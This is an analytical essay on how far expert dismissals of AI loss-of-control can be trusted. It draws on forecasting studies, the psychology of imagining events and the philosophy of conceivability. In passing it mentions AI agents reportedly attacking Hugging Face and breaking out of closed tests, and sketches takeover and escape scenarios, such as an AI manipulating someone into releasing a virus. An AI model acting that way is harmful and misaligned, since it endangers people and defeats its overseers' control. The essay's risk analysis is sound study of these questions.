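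To get a fair sample, researchers would have to choose the dismissals without knowing how they turned out. They could search every issue of certain scientific journals and newspapers from, say, 1900 to 1980 and collect every statement by a qualified specialist that some definite thing would not happen. One team would record what each expert said would not happen, by what date, and why. A second team, which had not seen the experts' names or reasons, would decide whether it had happened. If 6 dismissals in a random sample of 200 had proved wrong, the estimated error rate would be 3%, and the true rate would probably lie between about 1% and 6%. With a larger sample, the researchers could compare dismissals based on a general limit with those based on the lack of a known method.

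Researchers counting how often expert dismissals fail would have difficulty with claims that something will never happen, because such a claim can still be refuted however long it has held. Simon Newcomb's dismissal of powered flight, for example, held until the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. The researchers would therefore have to report how many dismissals had failed within 10, 25 and 50 years, and count the rest as unrefuted so far.

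No sampling method can remove survivorship bias from the record of experts dismissing human extinction. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had been wrong and a bomb had burned the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to record their mistake. Anyone who checks will therefore find that all past dismissals of extinction were correct, whether the risks were tiny or large. Evidence from beyond Earth, such as Giddings and Mangano's old stars, avoids this problem. A limited loss of control would leave people to record it, so the absence of one so far is some evidence against the risk, though mostly the risk from the weaker systems of the past.

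### What reviews of technology forecasts found

No review seems to have drawn the sample of dismissals described above. Several reviews have scored large sets of technology forecasts, and their results are more mixed than the lists of blunders or the lists of false alarms suggest.

Mullins (2012), at the consulting firm the Tauri Group, checked a large collection of published forecasts against what had happened. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and forecasts that extended measured trends were more accurate than those that relied on expert opinion. This suggests that extrapolating the measured growth in AI capabilities is more reliable than intuition about when progress will stop. The finding is much less useful for judging whether a capable system would turn against its overseers, because nobody has long-run measurements of that.

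Kott and Perconti (2018) judged forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 to be quite accurate overall. So specialists can sometimes predict technology 20 or 30 years ahead. But the forecasters chose which technologies to write about, and probably picked ones they could already see coming.

Arb Research (2022) scored old predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. Asimov and Clarke were right roughly half the time and Heinlein less often. Half is respectable for predictions that reached decades ahead, but the figure means little without knowing how hard each prediction was, because anyone can score highly by predicting the obvious.

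These reviews mostly cover predictions that something *would* happen. Most imaginable inventions never arrive, so someone who is wrong about half the inventions they expect could still be right about 99% of the ones they rule out. The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so a reviewer can't tell whether a failed prediction was a confident error or a reasonable guess.

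## How accurate scored expert forecasts have been

Since the 1980s, psychologists have asked experts to put probabilities on future events and compared the numbers with what happened. Their studies, mostly of politics and economics, show roughly how often events that experts had ruled out happened anyway. They also show how well specialists and superforecasters predicted recent progress in AI.

### How to score a probability

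In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and domain experts (specialists in the question's subject) at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) define in *Forecasting Tournaments* as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so both groups did much worse on this question than someone with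 no idea would have. If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, both almost perfect.

One surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so researchers average the score over many questions. Squaring the difference also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. It worsens to 0.10 if she says 0%, and to 0.13 if she says 30%.

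The Brier score is much less useful for very small probabilities. If 1,000 unrelated events each have a 1% chance and ten of them happen, a forecaster who said 1% every time would average 0.0099. One who said 0.1% every time would average 0.0100, despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Checking calibration would reveal the error, because the second forecaster expected one event and ten happened. But that takes hundreds of forecasts, and nobody can collect hundreds of outcomes for human extinction. A sceptic with an excellent average score may still be saying 0.1% where 1% would be right.

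### Events that experts had ruled out

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of scored expert forecasts and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them (Tschoegl and Armstrong 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Tetlock and colleagues count about 29,000 predictions, probably because most questions produced several probabilities. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a government would strengthen its position at the next election, keep it or lose it. Experts rated each answer from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

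The political experts Philip Tetlock studied barely beat a rule that gave each possible answer a one-in-three chance. They did better than Berkeley undergraduates, hardly better than well-informed people from other fields, and worse than simple statistical rules. He told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that his major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident".

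About 15% of the events to which these experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. The physicist Leonard Mlodinow gave these figures in his New York Times review of a later book, Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) gives the same 15% for events that experts called "impossible or nearly impossible". Both are summaries for general readers, and Tschoegl and Armstrong's scholarly review doesn't include the 15% figure. Neither summary defines the cutoff for "little or no chance", which affects how bad 15% is. On a scale from 0 to 10, an expert who thought an event had a 4% chance would have had to round down to 0, so a few of the events rated 0 should have happened. If the category also included ratings of 1, up to a tenth of its events should have happened, so 15% is too many in either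 case.

Still, the 15% figure does not apply to everything an expert rules out. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2007), complained that the study made experts look worse than they are because Tetlock deliberately left out what Caplan called "dumb questions". Every answer on Tetlock's list was something a sensible person might expect. If Tetlock had asked whether Canada would invade France, every expert would have said no and been right. With all such questions counted, the error rate must be far below 15%.

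Even on Tetlock's hard questions, the experts' dismissals were somewhat informative. With three possible answers to a question, one picked at random would be right a third of the time. The answers that experts dismissed came true less than half as often.

Other results from the study favour sceptics. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary, *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts on average gave too much probability to change and to rare events, and too little to the status quo. An AI takeover would be a rare event and an enormous change, so a sceptic could argue that experts are likely to overestimate its probability. This is compatible with the 15%, because experts can overestimate rare events in general and still be too confident when they give one no chance at all.

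Accuracy also fell on questions about the more distant future. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock explains that his famous comparison of the average expert to a dart-throwing chimpanzee was true of many questions but not all. Experts beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead, and their accuracy was close to chance at three to five years. Predictions about losing control of AI by 2100 cover more than 70 years.

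Experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they believed. Tetlock called people who explain everything with one big theory hedgehogs, and people who combine many small ideas foxes. Hedgehogs gave probabilities of 0% and 100% more often than foxes and were less accurate. When events proved them wrong, hedgehogs changed their minds by only 19% as much as the rules of probability required, compared with 59% for foxes. Many experts defended a failed forecast by saying that the event had almost happened or would happen later. Both camps in the AI dispute could use these defences. Someone who predicts a takeover by 2029 can say in 2030 that it is late, and someone who said that AI agents would never attack a company can say that the first attack hardly counts. These defences are sometimes true, so it helps to ask experts beforehand what would change their minds.

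LeCompte also reports that forecasters who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident. Tschoegl and Armstrong explain that a confident hedgehog makes better television than a fox who hedges every answer. Most people hear about AI risk through the media, so the experts they hear from are probably more certain than the typical sceptic or concerned expert.

### Forecasters who did better

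Tetlock's experts took part anonymously and had little to gain from being right. From 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting competition. The first two years included more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by recruiting thousands of volunteers, training them in probability and combining their answers. Its best method of combining them gave a probability on the correct side of 50% in 86% of daily forecasts.

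Each year the team moved its best 2% of forecasters, the first superforecasters, into elite groups. Some experts had warned that these forecasters had just been lucky and would soon fall back towards the average. Tetlock and colleagues found no such fall between years. They also cite evidence that the project's forecasters were hardly more overconfident than weather forecasters, who get feedback every day.

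Superforecasters therefore deserve some trust when they give a probability for next year's election. But most of the questions they were scored on closed within months or a year or two, and they learned from the results. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that feedback on existential risk comes slowly and that it is hard to find early events that indicate how the distant future will turn out.

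### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to overcome this problem by asking the same people about both the near and the distant future. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They could earn bonuses for persuading others and for predicting what others would say. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the estimates for all causes combined, and the full report also gives an estimate for AI alone. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

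| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and four months of argument hardly changed either side's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because nobody could embarrass them by checking a forecast for 2100. In support, it reports that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

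The second observation is a fair sign of bias. The first is a weaker one, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2045 should give an ordinary forecast for 2024 and an alarming one for 2100. Confirmation bias would also explain why sceptics didn't change their forecasts, so it gives no reason to prefer the lower number.

The experts were also an unusual group. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Specialists willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers may well have been more worried than their colleagues.

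People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Few people are experts in all three, so part of the disagreement about AI probably comes from different general views of how fragile the world is. For example, someone who thinks governments handle crises badly would give higher estimates for all three, even without special knowledge of AI.

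### What had happened by mid-2025

By mid-2025, the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI had done better than either group expected. Besides the Olympiad, there were questions about three standard tests for language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

| AI result | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability domain experts gave it |
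|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat the four results as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

These four misses are closer to one mistake than to four, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models lay behind most of them. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. On each question, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. As evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, the four results together therefore have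 a likelihood ratio between about 2 and 65, probably nearer to 2.

The experts may have expected more change in general, as the results on the green technology questions suggest, without understanding AI any better.

| Green technology in 2024 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
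| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tonnes | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

Here both experts and superforecasters expected too much progress, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so knowledge and practice clearly helped.

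Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

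Sceptics can't use the success of the no-change rule as evidence about loss of control, because the rule never predicts the first occurrence of anything. It would have been right about loss of control every year so far, but it would also have been right about atomic bombs every year until 1945. The trend rule can be used to predict test scores, but it can't be used for loss of control because nobody has a long series of measurements of how much control people have over AI.

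The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' views on the risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, so neither sceptics nor concerned experts can say that the tournament's best forecasters favoured their side. With only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, a modest link could have gone unnoticed. But superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, and this is the only direct test of whether people with that skill tend towards one view of long-range risk.

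### How AI researchers' own dates have fared

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic about how quickly their field would progress. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstract concepts in one summer. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined this prediction and four other famous ones. They concluded that expert judgement about when AI will arrive has been unreliable, that experts are generally overconfident, and that explicit models do better than intuition.

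In each round of the AI Impacts surveys, researchers forecast when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They have revised their forecasts sharply in recent years.

| Survey round | Year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The forecast date moved by one year over six years, then by 18 years over the next two and a half. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Nobody can yet check the forecast for 2042, but so large a revision so quickly means that events surprised the researchers or that they overreacted. Forecasters who have already taken everything into account should move their dates later about as often as they move them earlier.

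The forecasts for single tasks were less one-sided. Grace and colleagues found that, for 15 of the 18 tasks on the list since 2016, AI researchers had moved their forecasts later by 2022 and 2023, presumably because progress had been slower than they expected. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved their forecasts earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. In 2016 they had expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but by early 2023 teachers were already complaining that students were handing in essays written by ChatGPT.

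The wording of a survey question changes experts' forecasts by as much as events do. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers put that year 17 years away. They asked the other half for the probability by certain fixed years, and those answers put the 50% point 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year revision in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The revision is still meaningful because both surveys used both wordings, but when a sceptic quotes one date from such a survey, the same researchers could have given a very different date if the question had been worded differently.

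More recent forecasts seem to have been too cautious again. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent test results suggest the median expert on its standing panel is substantially underestimating progress. Experts have therefore erred in both directions since 1956, and adjusting their forecasts on the assumption that they always underestimate progress would have made the forecasts less accurate for much of that time.

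### Errors about speed and errors about control

Concerned experts sometimes argue that since sceptics underestimated AI, they have probably underestimated the danger too. Whether that follows depends on why a sceptic is confident. The probability of losing control of advanced AI this century is the probability that somebody builds it, multiplied by the probability that people then lose control of it.

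Suppose one sceptic gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving this century and thinks that, if it does, people have a 2% chance of losing control of it. Her estimate of the overall risk is 0.2%. If rapid progress convinces her that advanced AI is certain to arrive, her estimate rises tenfold, to 2%. A second sceptic already gives advanced AI a 90% chance but thinks people would have only a 0.13% chance of losing control of it, so the same news raises his estimate from about 0.12% to 0.13%. Das, who cites a shortage of computing power and good data, resembles the first sceptic. The sceptics who spent eight weeks arguing with concerned experts in 2023 resemble the second, since they thought powerful AI very likely and catastrophe very unlikely.

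Speed may also affect the second probability, because faster progress leaves less time to test safeguards. The median expert on the LEAP panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Someone who had expected slow progress should now move towards their own estimate for rapid progress. But the Olympiad result doesn't show that either estimate was wrong, because each was a forecast for a given speed.

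A sceptic who gave an event a 2.3% chance and then saw it happen has a reason to be less sure about AI in general. It is a weak reason, because in the tournament people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-range risk. Concerned experts who correctly predicted rapid progress deserve just as little extra trust on the question of control. Ehrlich, for example, was right that the world's population would grow quickly but wrong about the famines.

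To test views on control, organisers would need to ask, for instance, whether an AI agent will break out of a closed test and attack another company before a certain date. A 2022 forecast on that question would have been much more informative than one about mathematics. The next large batch of tournament questions closes in 2030. One of them, again about the speed of AI progress rather than control, is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

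## What psychology finds about events people cannot imagine

Das said he had not seen a compelling argument for how AI could cause disaster, and many sceptics say the same. People who can't picture how something would happen tend to conclude that it won't. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1970s, mostly in areas unrelated to AI, such as elections, diseases and cars that fail to start. They have also found the opposite mistake, in which a good story makes an unlikely event seem likely.

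### How ease of imagining stands in for probability

Suppose someone asks you how likely the United States is to send troops to secure Saudi Arabia's oilfields in the next ten years. You can't look up how often this happens, so you start from the world as it is and look for a course of events that ends in an invasion. If you find one easily, you call the invasion likely. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) named this rule of thumb and suggested that people use it for many kinds of judgement.

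The rule works only as well as the person's picture of the world, and people tend to leave surprises out. Kahneman and Tversky gave students a story about a man who dies when a drugged driver hits his car at a crossing, and asked them to complete the thought "If only..." as his family might. When the story said he had taken an unusual route home, about half of the students first wished he had taken his normal one. Only about one in eight wished for a different route when he had taken his normal one. Nobody in either group wished he had reached the crossing two or three seconds earlier, although that would also have saved him.

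People imagine alternatives mostly by making the world more normal and rarely by adding a coincidence. Kahneman and Tversky thought this could explain why people trust their plans too much. Each step seems likely and no single mishap comes to mind, yet the chance of at least one mishap may be very high.

They suggested two further biases, which they had not yet tested. They expected people to overrate outcomes that follow from a dramatic event and underrate those that build up slowly. They also expected people to judge an outcome with one plausible story more likely than an outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. If they are right about slow change, people will underestimate the chance of passive loss of control, because a gradual change, such as a tax office slowly losing the ability to do its own work, makes a poor story.

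Imagining an event can also change how likely people think it is. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter better chances than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Having some students also explain the outcome they had imagined made no further difference.

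Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus (*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, 2012, first published in 1985). For some students the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and for others they were hard, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the illness, while trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it less likely.

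An expert who tries and fails to imagine a loss of control may therefore become more confident that it won't happen, without having learned anything about AI. The participants were students making quick judgements, though, and someone who has thought about a subject for years may be harder to sway.

### Children who call improbable events impossible

Shtulman and Carey (2007), in *Improbable or impossible*, asked 48 children aged four to eight and 16 adults whether various extraordinary events could happen in real life. Children and adults agreed that nobody can turn applesauce back into an apple. But the children often denied that anyone could drink onion juice or keep a zebra as a pet, while adults accepted that these were possible. The youngest children mostly said such events were impossible, and even the eight-year-olds said so much more often than adults did.

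Many other teams have since found the same thing, including with children in China and Iran, according to the review *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026). The children do understand chance in simple cases. They know that someone could draw the one red marble from a bag that also holds ten blue ones. *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2024) even found signs of this distinction in how two- and three-year-olds learn, so the trouble seems to arise when children have to say whether something could happen.

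Shtulman and Carey propose that a child tries to think of circumstances that would lead to an event, fails, and concludes that the event is impossible. Concerned experts accuse sceptics of a similar mistake. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in a later experiment six- and seven-year-olds could describe how somebody might get a peacock, for example from a pet shop, and most of them still denied that anyone could have one.

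Precedents help more. Goulding and colleagues report that children were more willing to believe in a pet zebra after hearing about a pet elephant. Learning how a juicer makes pickle juice persuaded them that a person could drink cauliflower juice, but learning how it makes apple juice did not.

Adults rarely make the children's mistake of calling improbable events impossible, even when they have to answer quickly. But they do seem to rely on precedents. Most people think somebody could live to 120 but not to 200, though few could name the biological fact that rules out 200. They probably know that a few people have lived a little past 100.

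If experts judge in a similar way, a detailed account of how people could lose control may do less to change a sceptic's mind than one incident that resembles it. The superforecasters who argued with concerned experts for eight weeks did ask for demonstrations rather than more theory. But precedents can also mislead people about how bad later events could be. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes a study of people who managed property on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the upper limit on the damage worth worrying about. The attack on Hugging Face may similarly make another attack of that size easy to believe in, while one a hundred times worse remains hard to imagine.

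### The missing branches of a fault tree

Engineers use a fault tree to work out how a system might fail. They write the failure at the top, list the main kinds of cause below it, and split each of those into more specific causes. The method works only if the list is nearly complete, so *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when causes are missing.

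The researchers showed students a tree diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Other students saw the tree without three of the six main branches, and they should have added the failures from those branches to their estimate for "all other problems".

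Students who saw the full tree put about 8 of every 100 failures under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues report that these students put only roughly 16 there, twice as many as the first group, and blamed most of the remaining failures on the three causes they could see. The team got the same result in a second study, in which people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all.

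Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The mechanics had certainly dealt with faulty ignitions, but they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. So people can know about a cause and still leave it out of their estimate because nothing has reminded them of it.

Another, more innocent explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, took the underestimate as established and compared this explanation with two others: that missing causes don't come to mind, and that people are unsure which branch a fault belongs under. In practice, trusting an incomplete list does as much harm as forgetting what it leaves out.

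Public discussion of AI disasters also draws on a short list of scenarios. Gulf News, for instance, describes nuclear war, an engineered disease, an AI that pushes people aside in pursuit of its goal, and a takeover of the internet. A reader who finds each of these far-fetched will probably assign too low a probability to "all other problems". The right probability is unclear. The researchers could estimate how many failures the missing branches covered because other students had seen the full tree, but nobody has a full tree for AI, and perhaps hardly anything is missing from the list.

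### Why detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the detailed story can come true only if the simpler one does. People often judge the detailed story more probable anyway, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 article, Tversky and Kahneman described asking professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. An invasion was only one of the ways a break could happen, but it gave the forecasters a reason for one, and the second group's typical estimate was about three times as high.

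Kahneman and Tversky had suggested why this might happen. They had noticed informally that people judge how likely a story is by its weakest step and pay little attention to how many steps it has. When people can't see how one event would lead to another, adding steps in between can make the ending seem more likely.

Concerned experts risk this error whenever they argue by telling stories. In a CNN report that Scripps News republished, Larsen said that it was "very easy for me to imagine" a much smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. By Carroll's account, this is easy for Larsen partly because he writes scenarios of the future for a living and has often imagined such things. The same error may help explain why AI Impacts' question about control got a higher median answer than its general question.

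Discussing a remote danger can have a similar effect on the public. In the 1970s biologists drew attention to the hypothetical risk that genetically altered organisms might escape from laboratories. Slovic and colleagues quote one observer's complaint that "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received", until people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, a general theory that also explains the fault-tree error. It holds that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. If a description covers many possibilities without naming them, people give it too little probability. In one experiment, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to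 73%. By this theory, "humans lose control of AI" should seem less likely than it would if someone spelled out the ways it could happen.

But spelling them out doesn't always raise the estimate. Steven Sloman and others found in 2004 that naming unusual examples could lower it. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people thought an outcome less likely when they learned the probability of each path to it, apparently because each number was small. A sceptic who works through a list of scenarios and finds that each has only a 1% chance may feel reassured, even though the list as a whole ought to be worrying.

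### The demand to say exactly how

Sceptics often ask concerned experts to explain how AI would defeat humanity. In the CNN report carried by Scripps News, Khlaaf said that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. Xing called it "handwaving" to appeal to a superintelligence that nobody can fathom, and said that legislators need a chain of physical evidence. Soares thinks the details do not matter, because he expects an AI that has improved itself to find methods that no human would think of.

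A concerned expert who meets the demand for a specific story has to offer an improbable one. If the story has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole story is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A sceptic can correctly say it will almost certainly not happen. But suppose there are 20 separate paths to a loss of control, each with a 1% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Refuting any one of them would lower the total by less than one percentage point.

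The 18% depends heavily on its assumptions. The paths are probably not independent, because most would need the same conditions, such as AI systems that work against their overseers and companies that fail to notice. The 1% figures are also guesses, and nobody knows how many paths there are.

| Assumption about the 20 paths | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent, 1% each | 18% |
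| Independent, 3% each | 46% |
| Independent, 0.1% each | 2% |
| All need a condition that has a 10% chance, after which each independently has a 10% chance | 9% |
| 1% each, but all succeed or fail together | 1% |

The 3% for the five-step story depends just as much on the probabilities chosen. If the first step has a 50% chance but each later one has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 20% chance. In both calculations, most of the disagreement is probably about these inputs. Dividing one path into several is also an easy way to lengthen a list of paths. Each part should then get a smaller probability than the original path, but Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch of the fault tree more weight when it was shown as two.

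There are ways of keeping control of AI, as well as of losing it, that nobody has listed. When Soares calls extinction the most likely outcome, he has to judge both that an AI could find a method nobody has thought of and that people would not find a new safeguard. Ehrlich made the second kind of judgment about food and was wrong, because people found new ways to grow more of it.

Demanding details is reasonable when choosing a policy. A government can't regulate chemical suppliers or inspect data centres without some idea of what it is trying to prevent. Xing's complaint also makes sense logically, because if a superintelligence can by definition get past any obstacle, no locked door or missing factory could count as evidence against the danger.

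But a claim can be testable without being a detailed scenario. For example, a concerned expert might predict that more capable agents will break out of closed tests more often unless developers train them differently. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, so it meets Khlaaf's standard, and the expert can make it without knowing which software flaw the agents would use.

### Predicting the winner of a chess game

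Concerned experts often defend the missing details with an analogy that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, has used for many years. If you play chess against a grandmaster, you can be almost sure you will lose, but you can't say which moves will beat you, because if you could predict them, you would play as well as a grandmaster.

Chess ratings show how strong such a prediction can be. In the standard formula, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the difference in ratings and a draw counts as half a point. A club player rated 1,800 who plays a grandmaster rated 2,600 should expect about one point from 100 games. Anyone can predict this from the two ratings without understanding chess.

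The analogy shows that "you can't tell me how" is not enough reason to reject a prediction. The sceptic replies that we can predict who will win at chess only because chess has fixed rules and each player has a long record of results. Both players also start with the same pieces, and a grandmaster who gives up a queen at the start can lose to a decent amateur. In a struggle with AI, people would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies, and could change the rules.

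Skill also matters more in some games than in others. Even a brilliant player can't reliably beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because either player can force a draw. RAND's obstacles to extinction and Xing's account of how hard it is to make a virus suggest that some parts of the real contest are like that. Computer security looks more like chess, because a more skilled attacker regularly finds moves that the defender missed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found several.

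To use the analogy fairly, a concerned expert therefore has to show that AI would be stronger at whatever the contest turns out to require. Developers can produce something like a chess rating for hacking and some kinds of persuasion by testing AI systems against human specialists. They have no comparable way to rate an AI's ability to hold on to power against people trying to switch it off.

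## Whether being inconceivable is evidence of being impossible

Someone who can't imagine how an AI would hold on to power may conclude that no AI could. Psychology helps explain why people draw this conclusion but doesn't show whether they are right. Philosophers have argued about this kind of inference for centuries, mostly in disputes about geometry, souls and consciousness. Much of their disagreement arises because they use "impossible" in several senses.

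### Kinds of possibility

An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A married bachelor is logically impossible, because the words contradict each other. A spacecraft that flies at three times the speed of light is logically possible but physically impossible, because it would break the laws of nature. Building a city of a million people on Mars by next Christmas would break no law of nature, but it is practically impossible, because nobody has the rockets, the money or the time.

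Whatever is practically possible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible. The reverse doesn't hold, as the spacecraft and the Martian city show. What is practically possible also changes over time. People could not have flown to the Moon in 1869 but did so in 1969, under the same laws of physics.

People who dismiss loss of control are nearly always talking about practical possibility. LeCun, for example, claims that the gradual way people develop AI can't suddenly produce a machine that rules them. He doesn't claim that an AI takeover would be logically contradictory or break a law of physics, so a critic can't refute him by pointing out that a takeover is logically possible.

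Philosophers mostly argue about yet another kind, metaphysical possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the usual definition, that something is metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one "possible world", or way the world might have been. Many philosophers think this includes worlds with different laws of nature. David Chalmers, who defends a link between conceivability and metaphysical possibility, thinks it very implausible that conceiving of something guarantees that it is physically possible. His example is an object that travels faster than a billion metres per second. Anyone can conceive of it, but it is physically impossible. So even if Chalmers is right about metaphysical possibility, just conceiving of a takeover doesn't show that it is practically possible.

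### Hume's maxim and its converse

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume endorsed the maxim that nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible. He reasoned that since we can form the idea of a golden mountain, such a mountain could exist. Menzies writes in *Possibility and Conceivability* that Descartes and Berkeley also took conceivability as the mark of possibility, though many philosophers have since rejected the connection.

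Even if the maxim is true, it doesn't follow that something is impossible because someone can't imagine it. That inference needs the converse, that everything possible is imaginable. The maxim doesn't imply its converse, just as "all whales are mammals" doesn't imply "all mammals are whales". The converse is also false if imagining means picturing. Nobody can clearly picture a figure with a thousand sides, as Descartes pointed out, but such figures are possible, and a computer can draw one.

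Hume himself sometimes argued the converse, that what we cannot conceive is impossible. He wrote that we can form no idea of a mountain without a valley, and so regard it as impossible. He was right about the mountain, but only because a mountain by definition rises above lower ground, which makes a mountain without a valley a contradiction. Our failure to picture one adds no further evidence that it is impossible.

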